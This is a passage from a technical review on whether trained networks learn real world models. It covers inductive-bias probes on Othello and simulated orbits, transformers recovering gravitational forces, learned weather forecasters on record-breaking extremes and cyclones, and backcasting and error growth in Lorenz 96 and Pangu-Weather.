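The taxi tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a network learns something new. Someone who knows Newton's laws needs only a few examples to learn a quantity that depends on those laws. Similarly, the way a network extrapolates from a few examples, called its inductive bias, should reveal which description of the world it uses.

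1. Choose a world model, which defines the true state that each input leads to.
2. Invent a task by giving every state an output of 0 or 1 at random. Inputs that lead to the same state always have the same output.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task, which means training it a little further on them.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks, using a fresh copy each time, and check which inputs tend to receive the same prediction.

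The researchers do not score the predictions as right or wrong, because the examples may leave several answers open. They calculate two probabilities,

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to different states )

where m(x) is the fine-tuned copy's prediction for input x, and the probability is an average over tasks and pairs of inputs. R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

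Suppose a counter starts on the first square of a small lattice of four squares in a row. Each move shifts it one square left or right, or leaves it in place. The inputs are four sequences of moves.

| Moves | Final square |
|---|---|
| Right | 2 |
| Right, right, left | 2 |
| Right, right | 3 |
| Right, stay, right | 3 |

Each invented task gives squares 2 and 3 the outputs 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, with equal probability. A network that tracks the square always gives matching predictions for sequences that end on the same square, so its R-IB is 1. The two squares have the same output in half of the tasks, so the network's predictions for different squares also match half the time. Its D-IB is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a perfect score here.

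Suppose a network ignores moves to the left, and its fine-tuning examples contain none. It places "right, right, left" on square 3. Its predictions for the two sequences that end on square 2 match half the time, while its predictions for the two that end on square 3 always match, so R-IB is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. There are four pairs of sequences that end on different squares. Predictions always match for the two pairs that include "right, right, left" and match half the time for the other two. The average is 0.75, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

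| Network | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the square | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores moves to the left | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Registers only which moves are legal | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network that registers only legal moves cannot distinguish square 2 from square 3, because the counter can move either way from both. That network has a perfect R-IB and the coin tosser has a perfect D-IB, so neither measure is enough by itself. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, and the results below use that scale.

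### Lattices and Othello

The researchers trained five types of network on real versions of this lattice with two to five squares. On the five-square version, all five predicted legal moves every time, but the transformer had an R-IB of only 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, had 0.78 and 0.92. These scores were high with few squares and fell as the number increased.

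An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it has to compress the past into something like a state. Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not encourage a transformer to keep a compact summary, because the model can look back at the whole sequence before every prediction. They add a training objective in which the transformer predicts its own next internal state from the current one and the next input. They prove that, if this training succeeds perfectly, the internal state must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

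After the networks had trained on millions of Othello games, their top predictions were legal moves at least 99 per cent of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer that learned the invented tasks from scratch, with no training on Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict Othello moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board when it learned something new.

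Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, like the third network in the invented example, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same moves and pairs that allow different moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and all five types of network showed a significant gap in the same direction. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong, but the moves they allowed frequently matched those of the true board.

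This is almost the reverse of Weinberger's thesis. The board, an ordinary human description of the game, is finer than the description these networks tended to use. The training task did little to encourage a finer one, since a network that only has to predict a legal move can treat two boards with the same legal moves alike. Networks in the simplicity bias experiments also ignored features that their training did not require.

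However, the merging was only partial, since a D-IB of 0.46 is well above zero. The networks had also learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers trained them to predict real properties of the board, such as which colour has more discs, the transformer previously trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the one without that training 75.4 per cent. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and was based on only a few networks.

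### Planetary orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a network could predict positions as a language model predicts words. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 20 billion of these tokens.

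On held-out systems, the model accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The states of a solar system vary continuously, so the probe needs a different measure of whether a network treats two inputs alike. The researchers used

similarity(x, x′) = −E[ (m(x) − m(x′))² ]

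which is close to zero if the predictions for x and x′ stay close together across the invented tasks. Each task used a weighted sum of the quantities in the true state. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simple model, which they call an oracle, that received the true state directly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

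They also tested it on gravity itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five formulas, all of them false. One was

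F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which makes the force depend on one mass and nothing else. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. It is more likely that the search returned a different strange formula each time because no simple formula fits those predictions.

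The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the transformer could not have inferred that mass from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so these values fix the scale of the force. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose relative masses can be inferred from their motions, and again got a false law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

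A network can score poorly on a probe and still have a good description of an orbit. The ellipse, the planet's place on it, its direction of travel and the star's mass together determine the planet's velocity, so Kepler's description can contain the same information as Newton's. A network that used ellipses might need more examples to learn quantities that are simple only in Newton's terms.

### Getting a transformer to compute forces

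In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the failure depended on how the network was set up, and they changed three things.

Liu and colleagues started with the bins. A transformer begins with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They examined the original network with a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86. The network had learned the broad layout of space but scrambled the detail, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. It could hardly compute an inverse-square law without accurate distances.

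In small experiments on a simple wave, the error in this internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore made the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Larger experiments with 7,000 bins improved more slowly as data increased. The simplest solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

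When a network predicts continuous positions and then uses its own predictions as input, small errors accumulate, and the simulated planet often falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. At every dataset size, networks that used continuous coordinates with a suitable amount of noise predicted better than those that used bins.

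These networks still did not compute forces precisely. When they could use up to 100 past positions, they fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Restricting them to the last two positions made them compute forces instead. The table gives the best R² that linear probes achieved.

| Positions available | Forces | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

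A standard approximation shows why this works. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun at time t, Δt is the interval between observations and M is the sun's mass, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² × GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

The first two terms on the right give the place the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the bend due to gravity. A network that has only two positions can easily extend the straight line, but to predict accurately it also has to compute the bend, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can avoid computing the bend this way by fitting a curve to them.

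The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore pick one that had not found the law. This counts against Breiman's view that accuracy is a guide to the mechanism.

### Whether the settings contain the answer

Liu and colleagues say that their assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is fair for the first two changes, since treating nearby points as similar and tolerating small errors would help with almost any physical measurement. Limiting the history to two positions is more specific. They chose that number because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order, meaning that the current position and velocity determine what happens next, and two successive positions are enough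 to estimate both. Kepler did not know this, and he would not have learned it from prediction error, which is lower with the longer history.

Their simulated world was also easier than the original one. GM was 1 for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass, which cannot be inferred from two positions. A network would need at least a third to measure how sharply the path bends, so one restricted to two could not compute the force in that world.

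Still, people contributed less here than in some earlier successes. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 from a neural network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. A preference for short histories is a much weaker assumption. Someone who did not know the law could try several lengths and keep the shortest that predicts reasonably well. That would be a version of the usual scientific preference for simple explanations. Andrews's argument applies either way, because a transformer with a long memory also has an inductive bias, which happens to suit ellipses.

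Liu and colleagues used linear probes instead of the inductive bias probe, so the reply does not overturn the original result. A linear probe shows that the force is represented in the network, but not that the network would use it when learning a new task. The researcher also has to know which quantity to look for.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) went back to predicting bins, using a transformer of almost the original size but only 100,000 training orbits. They fine-tuned it on 25 true forces per orbit, then scored how closely the directions of its predicted forces matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means at right angles on average. The ordinary transformer scored 0.34. A version that used positions relative to the star, and had extra training on how its internal description of each body should change over time, scored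 0.54. These figures come from a single training run.

They also found that predictions can become more accurate but less physically consistent. A real planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, velocity and distance from the star, stays constant along its orbit. When they added a component that computes the bodies' relative positions and motion, the average squared error in position fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the drift in the predicted orbits' angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on their scale.

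### Language models

The networks in the orbit experiments are small by current standards and were trained only on orbits, whereas a large language model has learned from physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions from an orbit, with the true strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but referred to the forces only as "outcomes".

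Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The formulas it found were simpler than those from the specialised transformer, but the researchers note that this may reflect differences in the experiment. The models could have stated Newton's law but evidently did not recognise it here. A prompt that named the quantity might have produced much better answers, so the test is better evidence of whether the models apply the law unprompted than of whether they can apply it at all.

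The taxi researchers had found a similar gap in older language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each, which gave it a compression score of 0.21.

No published study appears to repeat either test on the far more capable language models of 2026. The related *NewtonBench* (2025) has language models try to discover laws by experimenting on simulated systems. It argues that earlier benchmarks reduced discovery to fitting a formula to fixed data. A model that does well when asked to find a law may still not use that law in its ordinary predictions.

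The full probe requires fine-tuning many copies of a model, which Vafa and colleagues could not do with these three commercial language models because they are proprietary. It also requires the researcher to specify the true states in advance. Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's state, or for groups of boards with the same legal moves, because they already had those descriptions in mind. They leave it to future research to work out automatically which description a network uses. In a domain where nobody knows the true states, a good score in a simulated solar system would be only indirect evidence that the same kind of network had found the law in that domain.

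## Testing outside the training record: weather forecasting

Weather is an unusually good subject for testing a learned predictor on unfamiliar cases. Meteorologists know the physical laws well enough to build strong forecasting models to compare it with, and they can check forecasts within days. The atmosphere also keeps producing conditions absent from any training set, especially as the climate warms. A predictor that only summarises past patterns should do badly in those conditions, while one that has learned something like the physics might do well.

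### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. A computer applies the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Many clouds and most turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers write formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate their combined effect. The leading physics model is the IFS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It produces a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread of the ensemble forecasts indicates how uncertain the weather is.

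A learned forecaster replaces the equations with a neural network N,

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t and the step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step, the program runs the network ten times and uses each output as the next input. In Pangu-Weather, a well-known example, the state consists of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure data at 13 levels, plus four surface measurements, for about a million points around the globe. That makes roughly 72 million numbers.

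Most of these networks learn from about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 combines historical observations with a physics model, which fills the gaps between them. The training data therefore already contain a good deal of human physics, and the networks usually take their starting states from a physics model too. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". A network can still forecast better than the physics model behind its training data, because observations keep correcting ERA5, so it stays close to what the atmosphere did.

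Learned forecasters are now in daily use. ECMWF made its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, operational in 2025, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), and it still runs its physics ensemble. Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a regional physics model that gave useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the North China floods of July 2023 3 days ahead when a global physics model supplied the conditions at its borders, and 8.5 days ahead when the learned model Pangu-Weather supplied them.

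### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned forecasters on weather beyond the limits of their training data. For each grid point on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, 162,751 values broke the heat records, 32,991 broke the cold records and 53,345 broke the wind records. Each value is for one grid point at one time, so a single heatwave can account for many of them, and the number of independent events is much smaller.

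The researchers compared HRES with three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three networks predicted wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

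The networks' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if capped near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and HRES underestimated heat and wind extremes much less than the networks did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical principles continue to hold in unrecorded conditions.

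Judging forecasts only on events that happened can be misleading, because someone who predicts a record every day will never miss one and their false alarms will not count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured precision, which false alarms reduce, and recall, which missed records reduce. HRES had higher precision than each network at the same level of recall. They also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only places and times where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, although there were far fewer of these cases.

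The networks also tended to predict records at the same places and times as each other. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlation does not prove this, since accurate forecasts would agree too. Stronger evidence is that different networks missed the records in the same direction. If all three had forecast a temperature just below a record, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

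### Why a forecast of the average misses records

Two replies appeared in October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record* by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both argue that HRES was the wrong comparison. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES follows one possible course of the weather.

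An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that July afternoons in some town average 30°C with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a physics model's forecasts miss the true temperature by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then

30 + 0.8 × (physics forecast − 30)

where 0.8 is 4² / (4² + 2²). This formula moves every forecast a fifth of the way back towards 30, because a forecast of 42 is more often an overestimate of a cooler day than an underestimate of a hotter one. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in degrees.

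| Forecast | All days | Days that reach 42°C |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moved towards the average | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The adjusted forecast is better overall but worse on the hottest days. Its shortfall grows linearly with the temperature, averaging 2.4 degrees when the temperature reaches 42 and 3 degrees when it reaches 45. The adjusted forecast shows the same patterns that Zhang and colleagues found, even though it is the best possible forecast by its own standard and has not failed to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues likewise conclude that even an ideal forecast of the average would underestimate events selected for being extreme.

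If we select the days in this example on which both forecasts exceed 40°C, the adjusted forecast still has a typical error of 1.8 degrees, compared with more than 3 for the physics model. An ideal forecast of the average should therefore be more accurate than the physics model when cases are selected by forecast. GraphCast was less accurate when real cases were selected this way, which suggests that it had some further weakness on records that the example does not explain.

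Other evidence points the opposite way. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research by Biegert and others, who gave learned forecasts and HRES the same statistical correction and found that the learned forecasts often contained more information about extremes. They also re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset used as the true weather could reverse the ranking of models. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather are both approximations, and they differ enough at the extremes to affect the result.

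### Forecasting probabilities instead of averages

Newer networks avoid the averaging problem by producing ensembles of forecasts, each showing a possible course of the weather. The share of forecasts that break a record gives the probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these networks to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same historical data.

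Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both models with the IFS ensemble and with a version of it that had a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| IFS with correction | 14% | 9–16% |
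| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover different lead times. They show that the IFS ensemble missed many records because its forecasts were too similar to each other and too cool. A simple correction can largely fix this, but it did not close the gap in the Brier score, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the record heat may therefore have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead defined records relative to 1979 to 2021, and also measured the margin by which each new extreme exceeded the old one, in units of the usual local variation. They compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble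 at lead times from two to ten days. The learned ensembles did better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage for heat grew with the margin, partly because the IFS ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and lead time increased.

The newer networks therefore do not share the earlier ones' failure on heat records. But a local record is a fairly mild test of extrapolation for a network trained on the whole globe, because a temperature that sets a record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere.

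### Removing strong storms from the training data

A stricter test is to remove a whole class of extreme events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, another learned forecaster. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. The researchers trained some versions of the network on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and others without the periods that contained storms of Category 3 to 5, either anywhere in the world or in one ocean region. They then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

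The research group envfluids reports that the network could not forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. It had trained on thousands of weaker storms but had not learned how a storm grows stronger than those. However, a network trained on strong storms in one region showed some ability to forecast them in another.

The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was a natural test of this ability, because it was about twice as heavy as any in the training data for the region. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun and others examined forecasts of the event. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned forecaster, predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that the researchers attribute this to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data. They call this transfer of experience between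 regions translocation. It is a useful form of generalisation, because the network has to recognise that a storm in one region develops like a storm in another, but it does not help when the training data contain no example from any region.

A newer result suggests that learned systems can sometimes go beyond every example in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates possible rainfall patterns. Its developers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated storms in that range, and some approached the longest and most intense of those withheld. But the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and told it to generate an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict an extreme storm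 from the state of the atmosphere, which is harder.

### Tracks and peak winds of tropical cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on where a cyclone will go and how strong it will be, which are what forecasters want to know for most storms. Their main test used GenCast and FGN (the method behind WeatherNext 2) on cyclones from 2025. They took 49 forecasts from each system, starting 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement, and used a tracking program to find the storm in each forecast. They then estimated a probability map from the predicted positions and scored each system by the probability density it gave to the storm's actual position.

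FGN did better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms with enough tracks to compare, and GenCast did better for 78 per cent. The score counts only forecasts in which the program found the storm. This did not favour the networks, since the program found the storm in 79 per cent of FGN's forecasts and 66 per cent of the IFS's. FGN was also best at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

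The improvement was less clear in networks from a few years earlier. In the same study, the original GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the IFS ensemble for 68 per cent of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the one for the records. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

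FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times. Both had extra training on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger storms, but their predicted intensities stayed close to those in ERA5. Because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, the networks may have learned this bias from their training data. Chalumeau and colleagues regard this only as a possibility, since the resemblance to ERA5 does not prove that the training data caused the error.

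*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an operational model trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were at least as accurate as those from leading operational models with one day less lead time. Its inputs were far coarser than those of regional physics models. A network can evidently infer a storm's intensity from coarse data if its training targets record that intensity accurately.

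Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether the predicted storms were physically consistent. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, −0.84 in GenCast's and −0.88 in ECMWF's operational data. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately and never directly rewarded the model for getting this relationship right. But FGN may have learned the relationship only as a regular pattern, as the networks in the orbit experiments learned ellipses without computing forces.

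### Predicting the past

These tests show where learned forecasters succeed but not why. An influential 1994 estimate suggested that forecasting from past weather alone would need about 10³⁰ years of data, because the method then was to search for a past atmospheric state that closely matched the present one. Networks work with about 40 years of data. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on what the training data leave out.

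They began by training networks to run the weather backwards. A backcasting network has the same design and training data as a forecasting one, but it receives today's state and learns to produce yesterday's:

x(t − Δt) = M(x(t))

The researchers measured skill by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather, on maps of the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. By convention, a forecast is skilful while this correlation is above 0.6. With ERA5 and a 24-hour step, the forecasting network was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead and the backcasting network up to 6.5 days back.

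Skill in the backward direction is surprising, because friction, mixing and heat conduction destroy information about the past. Suppose that the temperature along a metal bar varies in a wave. Over a time t, conduction shrinks the wave by a factor of

e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how well the metal conducts and k is larger for finer waves. Running the equation backwards turns the minus sign into a plus, so the wave grows, and so does any error in measuring it. An error at half the wavelength grows at four times the rate. The atmosphere has a huge range of scales, and the errors at the finest scales would ruin a backward calculation almost at once. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of a simplified atmosphere backwards, the solution did blow up.

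The networks also lack the butterfly effect in a specific sense used in meteorology, as Tobias Selz and George Craig first reported in 2023. In a physics model, tiny errors grow very fast at small scales and spread to larger ones, and the smaller the initial error, the faster it grows. Better measurements therefore bring smaller and smaller improvements, and there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast. In the networks, a small disturbance can still have large consequences, but small errors all grow exponentially at the same rate. Every tenfold reduction in the initial error would then extend the forecast by the same number of days, without limit.

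Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified physics model of the global atmosphere. This rules out a cause specific to the way ERA5 combines a model with observations. They suspected that the cause in both cases was coarse-graining, which leaves small and fast processes out of the training data.

### Varying the detail in a small artificial atmosphere

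Nobody can give a network every detail of the real atmosphere, so the researchers used Lorenz 96, a small set of equations that meteorologists often use as a stand-in for it. It has 8 slow variables X, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast variables Y, which represent small-scale processes. Each X is connected to 32 of the Ys. With the settings in this experiment, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

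dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

The products pass disturbances between neighbouring variables, the terms −Xᵢ and −10 Yᵢ,ⱼ act like friction, and the 20 is a constant push that keeps the system moving. The last term in each equation connects the two scales.

The researchers trained 12 networks of the same general design, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received both scales and others only the slow variables. Their steps were 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the step the researchers used to calculate the true path. A network with only the slow variables and the longest step is in much the same position as a real weather network. It forecast accurately, could also backcast, and had no butterfly effect.

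A network with both scales and the shortest step behaved much more like the true system. Its backcasts blew up, and tiny errors grew at a rate that depended on their size. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. The table shows how fast very small errors grew in the slow variables, with higher numbers meaning faster growth.

| System | Error growth rate |
|---|---|
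| True equations | 21.9 |
| Network with both scales, shortest step | 26.8 |
| Network with slow variables only, longest step | 2.8 |

So the network that left out the small scales had learned a calmer system than the real one, in which its own errors had much less effect. All the networks were trained to minimise squared error, so forecasting an average cannot be the main reason some lacked a butterfly effect.

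The fast variables may still contain useful information. Extra information never makes the best possible predictor worse, but real networks make errors, and those errors can spread quickly through the fast variables. The network with both scales also had a harder task because it had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8. Its typical error in the slow variables after one short step was 0.038, nearly as large as the other network's error of 0.048 after a step ten times as long. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from having learned less well.

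### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather allowed a similar comparison with real weather, because its developers had released four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. All four learned from ERA5 at full spatial detail. They normally work together, with the 24-hour network taking most of the steps and the others filling in the remaining hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one by itself, without further training.

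As the step became shorter, small errors grew faster and their growth came to depend on their size. In the 1-hour network, they grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as in physics models. The range of skilful forecasts also fell, from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

Coarse-graining is one possible reason for this fall, and the number of steps is another. The 24-hour network reaches the end of its skilful range in about nine steps, whereas the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to forecast two days. Every step adds some error, and the networks were trained only on single steps, so a network that takes more of them would probably do worse anyway. The 1-hour network also became unstable near the poles and produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. The researchers excluded the polar regions from their main measurement of error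 growth, but they accept that some of the growth reflects instability rather than anything the network learned about the weather. The Lorenz 96 experiments are better evidence about the cause, because in those the researchers could also add and remove the small-scale variables.

### Learning the effect of small scales without representing them

Small-scale processes still influence the large-scale weather in the training data. A group of thunderstorms, for example, warms the air high above the ground and changes the winds over a wide area. A network that never receives data on individual storms can still learn how the large-scale weather usually develops in conditions that produce them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that learned forecasters owe much of their accuracy to learning the average effect of small-scale processes without representing the processes themselves, which would introduce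 errors that develop rapidly.

Choosing a grid size is harder with physics models. A finer grid lets modellers calculate more processes directly and rely less on parameterisations, which are a leading source of error. But it also introduces small, fast motions whose errors spread to larger scales, so each increase in detail improves the large-scale forecast less than the last.

The same account explains how a network can predict the past. It estimates which earlier large-scale state most likely led to the present one, rather than running the physics backwards. It trains only on states that the atmosphere actually visits, so it does not learn the explosive behaviour that ruins a backward calculation. The data also leave out the scales where friction and mixing are strongest, and what remains is closer to reversible. It is still not fully reversible, since the past was harder to predict than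 the future in every system tested. With ERA5, the difference was largest in the tropics, where heating and rising air make the atmosphere least reversible.

These networks seem to benefit from discarding details that physicists try to include, which is a different source of success from the one Weinberger proposes. However, a parameterisation may give the same answer for two large-scale situations in which thunderstorms have different effects, and a network could have learned to tell those situations apart. That would be finer structure in the sense defined earlier, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test for it.

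The lack of fine detail seems to help networks predict large-scale weather a week ahead, but it may be a disadvantage for other purposes. Probability forecasts several weeks ahead depend on errors growing at a realistic rate, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the missing physics may be one reason why networks struggle with unprecedented extremes. They are most concerned about networks that simulate the climate over decades. These networks often learn from daily or six-hourly data on coarse grids, and in simplified tests, data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to external changes. The average effect of the small scales may itself change as the climate changes, and a network that learned this effect from the past 40 years has no equations for calculating the new one.

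## Extracting what the model found and teaching it to people

People can sometimes work out what a network relies on and learn to use it themselves. If their own decisions or predictions then improve, the network had found something that people can grasp but their old rules left out. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because people may be unable to grasp the structure, or the researchers may have extracted or taught it badly.

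Researchers have tried to extract what models found in games, court decisions, heart recordings and number theory, and to teach it to people. In chess they could teach it only by example, but in number theory they could write it down and prove part of it.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

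For each position, every layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of numbers, z, with up to 16,384 entries in the two layers the researchers searched. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

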